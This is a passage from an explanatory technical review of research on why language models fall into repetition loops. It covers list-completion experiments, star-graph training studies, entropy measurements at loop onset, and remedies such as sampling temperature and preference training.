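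To test significance, the researchers shuffled each list 1,000 times and averaged the resulting scores. They compared the real scores with these averages using a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank. For all 14 models, on three sets of answers each, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

These results rule out a random order, but they would probably look similar if the blocks came in another order. The researchers also note that U was always positive, but this doesn't help because U counts comparisons and cannot be negative. Their plots of the individual lists are better evidence for the direction, since they show correct items at the start and repeats at the end.

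Part of that order also follows from the definitions, because a repeated colour must come after its first appearance and so can't be the first item in a list. If the labels moved with the items when the researchers shuffled a list, some shuffles put repeats where no real list could have them.

### Variety falls as answers get longer

DiversityScore, the researchers' measure of degenerate text, is the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number. Suppose a model fills its 25 places by naming the five ring colours five times. If each colour is one token and we ignore numbers and punctuation, the score is 5/25, or 0.2. In a verbatim loop, the text keeps getting longer without adding different tokens, so the score falls towards zero.

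Ordinary writing also reuses words, so the researchers compared the biographies with Wikipedia text about the same people. Up to 512 tokens, the Wikipedia text almost always scored above 0.6. The weaker models fell below 0.5 at about 150 tokens, meaning that more than half of their tokens repeated earlier ones. Llama 3 8B kept slightly more variety, but its score also fell towards zero as the text grew. Ivgi and colleagues conclude from the gradual decline that models become repetitive by degrees.

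It is less clear that uncertainty caused the decline. According to the main text, the researchers chose very well-known people for this test because models should be least uncertain about them, but the figure caption describes these people as rare. If the main text is right, variety fell quickly even for the people the models knew best. The models may still have run out of facts after a few sentences, but length could explain the decline just as well.

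### Higher temperatures and invitations to stop

The researchers sampled five answers per question from Pythia-12B at each of several temperatures. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less, but it invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Raising the threshold in nucleus sampling also made the model repeat itself less and invent more.

Random sampling can break a repetition loop even when copying is very likely, but it cannot supply a correct answer when none remains. If each copied token has a fixed probability of 0.99, the chance of leaving the loop within 100 tokens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Once the model has listed all five Olympic ring colours, though, the alternatives to a repeat include purple and orange, which are just as wrong.

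The demand for 25 items does not fully explain the results either. When the researchers removed the number and wrote only "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:", the trends across model sizes were the same. Larger models still added made-up items and rarely changed the subject. However, changing the subject is the main way a base model can end a list. Developers often train base models on text cut to a fixed length, and Ivgi and colleagues note that the models therefore tend not to produce an end-of-sequence token.

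In another experiment, the researchers tried to make it easier for base models to stop a list when they ran out of answers. Before each question, they showed the models three short example lists, each of which followed a request for 25 items but ended when the answers ran out. One list gave the two moons of Mars and then moved on to a new subject. Pythia and OLMo became only slightly more likely to change the subject in this way. Llama 2 did so often and Llama 3 even more, although the proportion of invented facts still rose with model size.

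Many of the apparent topic changes that the researchers inspected repeated the same content or gave another list in the same format. Pythia-410M, which had seemed remarkably good at changing the subject, usually listed five facts and then repeated the list indefinitely.

Instruct models were told to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Some stopped slightly more often, while others went further towards completing the list and invented more facts. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that fallback behaviour is unavoidable in current pretrained models. This seems too strong given the Llama results, since three examples were enough to make those models leave the list often.

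### What newer models do

More recent work complicates the finding that larger models invent more. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 models, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 270 coding requests that could not be met, such as using a software package that does not exist. The models invented something in 54 per cent of their responses and refused in 31 per cent. For requests that were theoretically impossible or contradictory, the invention rate fell from 84 per cent in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32 per cent in those with at least 80 billion. For packages and features that do not exist, it fell from 88 to 61 per cent.

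The trends may be compatible, because the studies cover different ranges of ability. Very small models repeat themselves because they cannot invent well. Somewhat stronger models can invent, and even stronger ones may learn to recognise that a request is impossible. Invention would then rise with model size at first and later fall. This explanation is tentative, because one study counts items in a list and the other counts whole responses.

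Repetition still occurs in strong models. *The Shared Word* (2026) examined the mistakes of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and a much weaker model on Dutch word puzzles. When models ran out of tokens without giving an answer, they had mostly been cycling through the same candidates. The best human participant left the line empty when no candidate seemed good enough. *LZ Penalty* (2025) also documents a repetition loop by Gemini 2.5 Pro in the code editor Cursor, though it describes such loops as uncommon.

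Models can also repeat what they have made up, as in the planets list. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that, among false answers to SimpleQA trivia questions, 17.8 per cent of DeepMath-Zero's and 5.6 per cent of GLM-4-Z1-32B's contained a repeated false statement. In one case, DeepMath-Zero repeated a false sentence and never gave a valid answer. Counting invention and repetition as separate outcomes can hide this overlap.

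The 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* restates the full ordering from correct facts to verbatim repetition, but cites the 2024 results for it. We know of no study that retests the ordering within a single answer on models newer than Llama 3.

### The list itself may invite another item

A numbered list makes another item likely, whether or not the model has the information to fill it. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) shows that the format of an answer can strongly affect how much models make up. He gave models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and asked what people thought of it. The same information was missing each time, but the required format varied.

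GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 per cent of trials when it could answer in prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to complete a form with required fields. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option to the form reduced this to zero. The option helped much less with the nine open models, which still invented a reaction in 60 to 100 per cent of trials.

Another test asked GPT-5.5 about customer calls with no transcript. The model invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed set, but it never invented a quotation for a free-text field, because it could write there that none was available. A numbered place for a colour is more like the fixed set, since a disclaimer would look out of place there. The experiments by Usman, an independent researcher, concern invention and not repetition, but they show that a change of format can have a large effect even when the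 model's knowledge stays the same.

The list format may also directly encourage copying. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that repetition after ordinary text and after prompts with a pattern to follow can look identical but involve different token probabilities and internal activity. A long list is also a pattern, so repeats near its end could come partly from the pattern and not only from a lack of answers.

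### Length increases along with uncertainty

Later items in a list have more earlier items that they could repeat. This alone can make repetition rise, as a simple example shows. Imagine a program that picks each item at random from the same 20 colours and has no memory of what it has already picked. The probability that item k repeats an earlier one is

1 − (19/20)ᵏ⁻¹

The program's chance of repeating an earlier item is 5 per cent for the second item, 23 per cent for the sixth and 71 per cent for the 25th. Repeats become much more common as the list grows, even though the program's uncertainty stays constant and it has no tendency to copy. A rise in repetition is therefore weak evidence of a rise in uncertainty. The program would rarely produce the long unbroken runs of repeats that Pythia did, so this effect cannot be the whole explanation.

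The questions about made-up people raise a similar difficulty. A request for the manga of Haru Tanemura has no correct answer, even for the first item. If a model first invents titles and later repeats them, the change cannot be due to running out of correct answers. The model may have run out of plausible inventions, or the growing list may have made copying easier.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists three possible reasons why factual errors increase with the length of an answer: earlier mistakes lead to later ones, a longer context is harder to use, or the model runs out of facts it is confident about. Only the third describes a model with no viable next action, which the fallback explanation requires.

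Short responses can also be repetitive. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes one with extreme repetition that still ended with an appropriate answer. Models can repeat themselves even when no one has asked them a difficult question. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8 per cent of texts that models wrote without a set task contained degenerate text, with rates of 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek models and 10.3 per cent for Qwen models. These models did not have to supply any particular fact, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain all of their repetition.

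### The shift towards copying

Ivgi and colleagues provide only indirect evidence that models shift towards copying when they have no viable continuation. When a list had more entries than its subject had valid answers, their models often repeated earlier items late in the list. Under greedy decoding, each token of a repeat must have been the most probable one at that point. We cannot tell whether this was because the alternatives had become less probable, because copying had become more probable, or both.

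Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty by asking models for facts that do not exist, but they did not report how uncertain the models were when repetition began. Their data could help answer this, because they saved the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at every step. These do not give the full entropy, but they show how much probability lies outside the top five. If the top five add up to 0.4, for instance, the other 0.6 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

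A fair comparison would also need lists of the same length that do not run out of correct answers. Researchers could ask a model for 25 countries in Africa, which has 54, and for 25 Olympic ring colours. By item 15, both lists would have the same format and the same number of earlier items to copy, but only the colours would have run out. The fallback explanation predicts more repetition in the colours list, with a flatter distribution just before the first repeat. If the model repeated countries just as often while it could still recall more, length or format would be the better explanation.

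## Why an easy repeated step can beat a hard correct one

Copying can become the most likely next step because the alternatives have lost probability. Pipis and colleagues attribute that loss to training that fails to teach the model which next step is correct.

Pipis and colleagues published this account in December 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They later learned of a padding error in their experiments on small synthetic models (padding is filler that brings training sequences to the same length). They retrained those models and released a corrected version in October 2026. The retrained models still looped, but several of the figures changed.

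### A learner that cannot tell the hard steps apart

Proposition 3.1 in the paper describes training data with n equally common kinds of context. Each kind has its own correct next step, which follows with probability 1 − p. With probability p, an easy step follows instead, and this step is the same in every context. According to the proposition, a learner that cannot tell the contexts apart fits the data best by giving the easy step probability p and each of the n correct steps probability (1 − p)/n.

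The derivation is short. Because the learner ignores the context, it has to use one set of probabilities everywhere: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Next-token training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what actually came next, which here is

L = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another cannot reduce the loss, so each step's weight in the formula, divided by its probability, must equal the same number μ:

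p / q₀ = μ and (1 − p) / (n qᵢ) = μ

This gives q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). These add up to 1/μ, so μ must be 1, and the result follows. The loss is convex, so it has no other minimum.

In a hypothetical case of the proposition with p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step is more than twice as common in the training data as the easy one, so a perfect learner under greedy decoding would always make progress. The learner in the proposition has to divide the 0.7 probability among five hard steps, which leaves 0.14 for each. That is less than the easy step's 0.3, so greedy decoding takes the easy step every time.

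Under greedy decoding, the easy step wins whenever p > (1 − p)/n, which is equivalent to n > (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.3 this threshold is about 2.3, so the easy step wins if the learner confuses three candidates. With sampling, the chance of the easy step is about 0.81 at temperature 0.25, 0.48 at 0.5 and 0.30 at 1. Even at 0.25, the model would take the easy step only about four times in a row on average, so a long loop would also need lock-in or some other cause.

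The easy step produces a loop only if it is also cyclic, meaning that it returns the model to a position where it faces the same choice again. The proposition doesn't require the easy step to be a repeat.

### The star graph

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea in a setting where they could define every step, using a puzzle adapted from one that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. The puzzle uses a star graph, which has a central node, called the root, and several separate paths leading from it to different end points. Pipis and colleagues added a start node that leads to the root. The model receives the start, the goal, and a shuffled list of all the connections, and has to write out a walk from the start to the goal. G(5,5) has five paths of four connections each, and G(5,3) has five paths of two.

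In this puzzle, a progress-making action moves the walk closer to the goal, and a cyclic action moves it to a node it has already visited. The training walks move forward with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn because the model only has to copy the name of the start node from the prompt. Moving forward is also easy except at the root, where the model must find the one path out of five that ends at the goal. A model that could not tell the paths apart would face the same choice as in the worked example.

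The first step is hard because models train on such walks by predicting each node after seeing the correct previous ones. Every node on a path has a single connection leading forward, so the model can predict most of the path by looking up one connection at a time. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that, in the original puzzle, this leaves only one token, the first node after the root, from which the model can learn to search.

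The puzzle has a simple solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that a model could follow the path back from the goal and then reverse it, and attributes the failure to next-token training. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared six training objectives on star graphs, and only one, which involves predicting the order of upcoming tokens, led to perfect accuracy on G(5,5). Whether the root is a dead end therefore depends on how the model was trained.

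Pipis and colleagues trained Transformers, the networks behind current language models, from scratch on two million walks. The main model had 12 layers and about 85 million parameters. They also tried walks with some exploration. At the root, these walks took the correct path with probability 0.5, one of the wrong paths with probability 0.2, and the jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

On G(5,5), the models looped between the start and the root. Their greedy accuracy was as low as 5.48 per cent, while a model that guessed a path and followed it to the end would score 20 per cent. On G(5,3), the same architecture learned to pick the right path, and its greedy walks contained no loops. Both graphs have five paths at the root, so n in the proposition must be the number of steps a model cannot tell apart, rather than the number available.

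Shrinking the network brought the loops back on the easier graph:

| Layers | Parameters | Average returns from root to start, greedy | Average probability of jumping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 million | 52.96 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 10.35 | 0.472 |
| 12 | 85 million | 0 | 0.286 |

The proposition predicts that the easy step will keep its probability of 0.3, but the last column shows that it rose well above that in the small models. Part of the rise comes from the averaging, because walks with many loops contribute more visits to the root. When every walk counts equally, the averages for the two small models fall to 0.532 and 0.356, still above 0.3. Pipis and colleagues suggest that networks are biased toward simple patterns and so overlearn the easy step, but they leave this for later work. If the same happens in language models, copying becomes more probable in absolute terms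 as well as relative to its competitors.

### Loops with no hard step

The second mechanism doesn't require a hard step. In another set of training walks, each walk picks one of the five paths at random from the root and follows it to the end. If it misses the goal, it returns to the root and picks again. Each path has a probability of 0.2 on every visit, so no choice is the correct one.

The trained models came close to this distribution but slightly favored some paths, and these biases persisted from one visit to the next. Pipis and colleagues call these temporally correlated errors. A model's most frequent path had an average probability of about 0.21. Under greedy decoding, an advantage of one percentage point is enough to make the model take the same path repeatedly. If the biases had shifted at random between visits, the model would soon have tried all five paths.

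This result counts against the claim that a loop requires a dead end. Untried paths were available at every visit, and the model gave each of them nearly as much probability as the one it repeated. The distribution was flat before the repeat, as the fallback explanation predicts, but the uncertainty was aleatoric because the training walks were random at that point.

Temperature affects the two mechanisms very differently. The table gives the calculated probability of the repeated step in each case, assuming for the second mechanism that the other four paths share the remaining 0.79 equally.

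| Temperature | Easy step against five hard ones | Slightly favoured path among five |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Even a low temperature nearly removes the small preference, but the easy step keeps a large lead over each alternative. Consistent with this, walks from the retrained model with correlated errors averaged 29.56 tokens at temperature 1, compared with 29.92 for a perfect learner.

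Pipis and colleagues also removed these loops by changing the training walks. Each path already tried became less likely on later visits by a fixed margin, and the untried paths shared the probability it lost. For example, with five equally likely paths and a margin of 0.1, trying one path lowers its probability from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises each of the others to 0.225. Under greedy decoding, models trained on these walks reached 100 per cent accuracy and never took the same path twice.

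The correction affected this part of the paper most.

| Result on G(5,5) | Earlier version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Length at temperature 1 with exploration, relative to a perfect learner | about 4 times | 2.74 times |
| Length at temperature 1 with random choice of path | 44.7 tokens against 27.7 | 29.56 tokens against 29.92 |
| Greedy decoding with a margin of 0.1 | Fewer loops, but the same path ranked first on 61.6% of consecutive visits | No loops |

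In the earlier version, training that discouraged the model from returning to the same path reduced the habit but did not eliminate it. In the corrected results, correlated errors appear to be a milder fault that suitable training data can fix.

In a further experiment, the two mechanisms together make a failed step more likely than any untried one. On a graph with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. A model that cannot tell the paths apart at first gives them all equal probability. Once it has gone down a wrong path and come back, it can identify that path from its own text and assign it the training probability of 0.125. It still cannot tell the other nine apart, so they share the remaining 0.875 and get about 0.097 each, and greedy decoding picks the path that has just failed.

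Pipis and colleagues suggest this may explain the strong looping they observed. Under greedy decoding, the most visited path received 16.89 visits on average, and accuracy was 15.0 per cent. At temperature 1, accuracy rose to 79.8 per cent.

### Competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens occurred in it at least 20 times. Each model could write up to 30,000 tokens, with no repetition penalty. Six of the nine models allow a comparison of size and training:

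| Model | Learned from the outputs of | Looping under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | the OpenThinker3 models' teacher | 4% |

The first five are distilled models, or students, trained on reasoning written by another model, the teacher. Larger students looped less, and the OpenThinker3 students looped more than their teacher. Their teacher is much larger, so size could explain some of that gap, but it cannot explain the difference between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, which are the same size. The same patterns appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

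Reasoning models also looped more than the instruct models that Pipis and colleagues compared them with, some of which barely looped. In the proposition, the backtracking in a reasoning model's training text corresponds to a larger p. With five indistinguishable hard steps, greedy decoding picks the easy step only if p is above one sixth. A model whose training text rarely restates anything could therefore be just as unable to tell the hard steps apart and still not loop.

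The criterion is strict. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed it to 10 tokens occurring 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4 to 49 per cent, but nearly all of the newly flagged responses they inspected were false positives, such as responses repeating a formula that the model had good reason to reuse. The strict version misses a model that keeps making the same point in new words. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) suggests that this could matter a great deal. Under greedy decoding, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model used nearly all of its 16,384 tokens on 46 of about 500 problems. Only five of those responses ended with substantial verbatim repetition. In most of the others, the model was repeatedly checking its work.

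Comparing hard and easy problems tests the first mechanism more directly. For each model, Pipis and colleagues took the five problems it solved most often and the five it solved least often at temperature 0.8, then measured looping under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the hard problems and 13 per cent of its responses to the easy ones. The other models also looped more on the hard problems, except for the two Phi-4 reasoning models.

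We would expect this from the mechanism, but each group has only five problems, and difficulty is not independent of looping. A response that loops rarely reaches an answer, so a problem could count as hard partly because the model tends to loop on it. Hard problems also take more steps, and each step is another chance to start a loop. Guan and colleagues found that repetition made up a smaller share of failures on harder puzzles, not that it was less common overall.

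The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The mathematics was done by then, and the only step left was to stop. We could call this a dead end if we count ending the response as the step the model could not find, but that is very different from being unable to solve the problem.

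Other researchers have partly confirmed these patterns. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems and counted a loop when a model kept resuming from a point it had already shown to be wrong. A substantial fraction of the failures contained such loops under both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, and larger models looped less. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 thinking models that reasoned indefinitely on some prompts, while larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. However, Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation on LoopBench, their set of problems chosen to provoke loops, so the effect of size remains uncertain. No one appears to have independently replicated the star-graph experiments.

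### When the teacher takes over

A loop on a hard problem could begin because the problem is too hard for any similar model, because the preceding text makes it hard for any model to recover, or because this particular model cannot produce the next step. Pipis and colleagues separated these possibilities in two responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B by cutting each response off where a loop began and having the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from that point.

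In the first problem, twelve letters are split into six pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the last word on the sorted list contains G. The student worked out the number of possible pairings, but then kept explaining that the letters in a word are in alphabetical order. All five of its new greedy continuations from the point where the final loop began looped again, while none of the teacher's five did. The teacher's continuations followed two lines of reasoning, one of which reached the correct answer while the other missed a case.

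Pipis and colleagues then sampled 50 continuations from each model and asked GPT-5 whether each one contained at least one of the insights needed for a solution. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 found such an insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, it found one in 8 and 32. So progress was still possible from the student's text. The student also found an insight occasionally, which is consistent with a model that spreads its probability thinly over many candidates. This is the best evidence that the first mechanism operates outside star graphs, although it comes from one problem and relies on another model's judgement.

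The second problem is about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The student made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again, and repeated the mistake about five more times. When the teacher continued from the first contradiction, it found the error immediately in all five greedy continuations. At temperature 0.7, the teacher recovered in all 50 samples and the student in 19. Pipis and colleagues compare this loop to choosing the same wrong path in a star graph.

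Later in the same response, the student had to list the sets of three digits that add up to 17. It found all three sets and then kept rechecking them. This time the teacher's greedy continuations all fell into the same loop, even though 34 of its 50 samples at temperature 0.7 made progress.

Pipis and colleagues suggest that the repetitive text before the cut may have led the teacher into this loop. This seems a better explanation than their other one, which classes the loop as another case where an easy step beats one that makes progress. The next step was only to count the three sets and move on, and it is difficult to see why a 32-billion-parameter model that had just repaired a flawed proof would find that hard. If the repetitive text was the cause, a loop can continue after the original difficulty has passed.

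### Temperature as a partial remedy

Raising the temperature reduces looping, but the model still does not learn which step is correct. On G(5,5) with exploration, walks at temperature 1 were still 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's. At that temperature, a perfect learner takes the right path on half of its visits to the root, and a learner that cannot tell the paths apart takes it on 14 per cent. The second learner eventually succeeds because it gets more attempts. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap when learning errors are large, though it can be an effective fix when they are small.

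The long-response experiment in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* shows a similar effect in a real model. The model ran out of tokens on 46 problems with greedy decoding and on 16 with sampling. Only eight problems were in both groups, so sampling avoided 38 of the greedy failures but introduced eight new ones.

Retraining can do more. Liquid AI's July 2026 report, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, describes a method that finds the first token of the first repeat in each looping response, then trains the model to prefer up to 20 alternatives that it already considered plausible at that position. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3.5-4B's looping rate fell from 22.9 to 1 per cent, and its benchmark scores rose. Liquid AI was testing its own method, however, and found that longer training often created new loops.

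According to Liquid AI, the training taught the model nothing new about mathematics or code. If so, the model could often have continued successfully from the point where it looped, and needed only a small change in how it ranked tokens. Many of these loops would then have begun because the model chose a poor continuation even though workable ones were available. The company also found that after retraining, scores fell as the temperature approached 1. This suggests that reasoning models usually benefit from a higher temperature largely because it helps them avoid loops, and less because it helps them explore better ideas.

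Training stages also differ in how much they reduce looping. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, 15.74 per cent of responses looped before the model was fine-tuned on example answers and 14.98 per cent afterwards. The rate fell to 4.32 per cent after training on preferences between answers and to 0.36 per cent after reinforcement learning. These larger drops may have come from training on the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning does not always reduce looping, since Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 per cent of AIME responses and a version with some added reinforcement learning looped in 45 per cent.

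Developers of much larger models also train them not to loop. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centric models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, describes applying Liquid AI's method to all of them.

### From graphs to language models

In a star graph, each step is a single token. In a language model, a step such as the next line of a proof is a run of tokens. Pipis and colleagues argue that the proposition also applies to these runs. Training maximises the probability of whole runs, so the claim about what the model learns also holds for them. The claim about greedy decoding is less certain, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time without comparing whole steps.

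Suppose, as before, that five hard steps have a probability of 0.14 each and an easy restatement has 0.30. If all five hard steps begin with "So" and the restatement begins with "Wait", then "So" has a probability of 0.70 as the first token. Greedy decoding picks it, which commits the model to a hard step. The easy step wins only if the hard steps begin differently from one another or if the restatement can also follow "So". Spreading probability over many possible steps is therefore not enough to cause a loop, because the wording of those steps also matters.

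Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify every step a real model might take or measure the probability of each, because steps in ordinary language are hard to sort into distinct groups. They also expect several causes to act at once. One is lock-in, which they reproduced in star graphs by making one training walk in a thousand an endless loop. Chen and Wang found that loops are more common in structured output than in prose. Loops in structured output may have still other causes, since filling in a table seldom requires a difficult insight.

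The star graph experiments show that ordinary training can produce loops even when the data has no faults. The training walks never loop endlessly, and a perfect learner using greedy decoding would reach the goal without repeating. The experiments don't measure what share of real loops begins this way.

### From a hard step to an impossible one

Every experiment by Pipis and colleagues has a correct next step that the model fails to find or choose. The same is true in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which disguised mathematics problems by rearranging their text and told models how to reverse the change. On one such task, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. The paper describes this as looping, though average length alone cannot show it. A question with no answer is different because it has no correct step to which the model could assign too low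 a probability.

The proposition can still help if we add an exit as a second easy step. A learner that recognises both easy steps assigns each a probability equal to its frequency in the training data and divides the remaining probability among the hard steps. Greedy decoding would then choose the exit if exits were more common than restatements in similar situations in the training text.

That condition is hard to meet because a writer can restate a problem many times but gives up only once. Suppose every writer in the training text who meets an impossible problem restates it nine times and then gives up, so that nine out of ten steps are restatements. A model that ignores how many restatements came before will assign a probability of 0.9 to restating and 0.1 to giving up. Under greedy decoding it never stops, even though every training example ends with the writer giving up. At temperature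 1, it would stop after ten steps on average.

A real model's context includes its earlier restatements of a problem, so it might learn to stop after enough of them. To test this on a star graph, researchers could remove the goal from the list of connections, train a model on walks that search for a while and end with a "no path" token, and count how often the model writes that token under greedy decoding. If the model loops less as the token becomes more common in the training walks, the explanation would cover impossible problems as well as hard ones.

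## What happens to next-token probabilities before and at the start of a loop

According to the fallback explanation, a model's next-token distribution spreads out when the model reaches a dead end, and the model then starts repeating earlier text. Pipis and colleagues designed star graphs that make this happen. Duan and colleagues tracked entropy in real reasoning models before and after the text began to repeat. They report a period of uncertainty before loops of sentences, but trace loops of digits to a different cause.

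### Two kinds of loop

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a problem set, to provoke loops. It has seven tasks with 100 problems each, all written by GPT-5. Three tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division, and Newton's method, which approximates a root by repeated correction. The other four are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, truth-teller puzzles, logical paradoxes, and finding a path through a grid. Every problem includes an instruction to show each step, so the model cannot just give a remembered answer.

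The paper defines a numerical loop as one block of digits repeating back to back for more than 500 tokens, and a statement loop as the same sentence or group of sentences repeating a set number of times.

The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, fell into statement loops on 44.86 per cent of the problems, while the highest rate for any instruct model was 2.86 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking fell into statement loops on two of 700 problems (0.29 per cent) and numerical loops on 5 per cent.

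These rates would be much lower on ordinary questions. The same 7-billion-parameter model fell into statement loops 6 per cent of the time on 200 graduate-level questions from another benchmark, SuperGPQA.

Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues found no clear effect of model size, but their results differ by kind of loop:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
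| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14% | 44.86% | 62.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.14% | 37.14% | 56.29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.00% | 36.00% | 50.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.86% | 10.43% | 29.29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.99% | 5.43% | 27.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% |

Statement loops became less common as model size increased in both families. In Qwen3, numerical loops became more common, so the overall loop rate changed little. Three sizes per family are too few to establish a general rule, but the two papers disagree less about loops of sentences than their summaries imply.

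Model family matters more than size here. The largest distilled DeepSeek model in the table had over eight times as many statement loops as Qwen3-32B. Distillation alone does not explain the difference, because a later DeepSeek distillation into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had statement loops on 6.29 per cent of the problems, fewer than Qwen3-8B.

### From hesitation to repetition

Before a statement loop, the model often writes that it is stuck and then tries again. In one LoopBench puzzle, twelve people make statements about who is lying. Qwen3-32B found two consistent answers and wrote, "I'm at a loss. Both scenarios are valid." It then wrote that such a puzzle probably has only one answer, so it must have made a mistake. It returned to the same two scenarios and soon began repeating the passage verbatim.

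The puzzle does have two solutions. In one, A, D, F, G and I tell the truth, and in the other, B, C, G and L do. The model had therefore solved the puzzle and could have reported both answers. It reached an apparent dead end only because its reasoning assumed a single answer, not because it lacked knowledge.

Duan and colleagues describe a typical sequence for statement loops. The model first produces a dense run of words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Its sentences then start to repeat the same meaning in different words. Verbatim repetition follows, and entropy falls towards zero.

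The first stage was checked by comparing 50 looping responses with 50 that never looped. The hesitation words were more frequent in a fixed window just before verbatim repetition began than earlier in the looping responses or in the responses that never looped. The model's attention to these words also peaked in that window.

This count measures uncertainty indirectly, using a list of sentence openers that usually appear where entropy is high. Measuring the entropy at each token could also mislead. Suppose a model is certain to retry and equally likely to begin with "But", "Wait", "Maybe", "However" or "Alternatively". The entropy of that token is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, although only the wording is uncertain. This uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas the fallback explanation depends on epistemic uncertainty.

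The comparison is also correlational. A hard problem could cause both the hesitation and the loop. Comparing the window with earlier parts of the same response holds the problem constant, but the model may have used up its most promising ideas by then. Frequent hesitation can also accompany a dead end without leading to a verbatim loop, as in DeepSeek-R1's responses to questions with a missing premise.

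For the second stage, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal state over each sentence and sorted these averages into 200 clusters. Before verbatim repetition began, the responses they plotted were already cycling through the same few clusters. However, sentences in the same cluster can differ in meaning. One cluster from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B includes both a remark that the problem seems complex and a remark that an idea is not helpful. The clusters seem to reflect the kind of sentence the model is writing at least as much as its content, so a response that cycles through them might still introduce new ideas, each with a similar expression of doubt.

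### Reading the entropy at onset

In Duan and colleagues' plots for two models, entropy collapsed as soon as tokens began repeating, in both numerical and statement loops. It kept fluctuating in responses without loops. Pipis and colleagues describe a more gradual change, in which the next-token distribution looks relatively normal at the start of a loop and the model becomes more confident as the text repeats.

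Part of this difference may come from where each group placed the start of the loop. Once a model has repeated the first few words of a sentence, the earlier copy makes the rest easy to predict. A trace that starts at the first repeated word would therefore show normal entropy at first, while one that starts a few words later would already show low entropy.

Averaging can also hide the choice. Suppose a repeated sentence has 20 tokens, with 2 bits of entropy at the first and 0.1 bits at each of the others. The average is

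(2 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.195 bits

A smoothed trace would fall close to zero even though the model was still uncertain whether to begin the sentence again. To test the fallback explanation, we need the distribution at the first token of the first copy, ideally with tokens grouped by whether they continue the task, restate something or end the attempt.

Neither paper reports that measurement. If the next-token distribution at the start of a loop is typical, the model may be no more uncertain there than at many other points where it continues successfully. That would fit the account of small, persistent preferences in star graphs at least as well as the account of a dead end.

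If a fallback can hide the uncertainty that led to it, as Ivgi and colleagues suggest, both high and low entropy before a loop could be taken to support the fallback explanation. A fair test needs another source of information about uncertainty, such as the model's internal activations. Applying classifiers like those of Ahdritz and colleagues just before loops would show whether a model was missing knowledge despite a confident output distribution.

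### Predicting a loop before it starts

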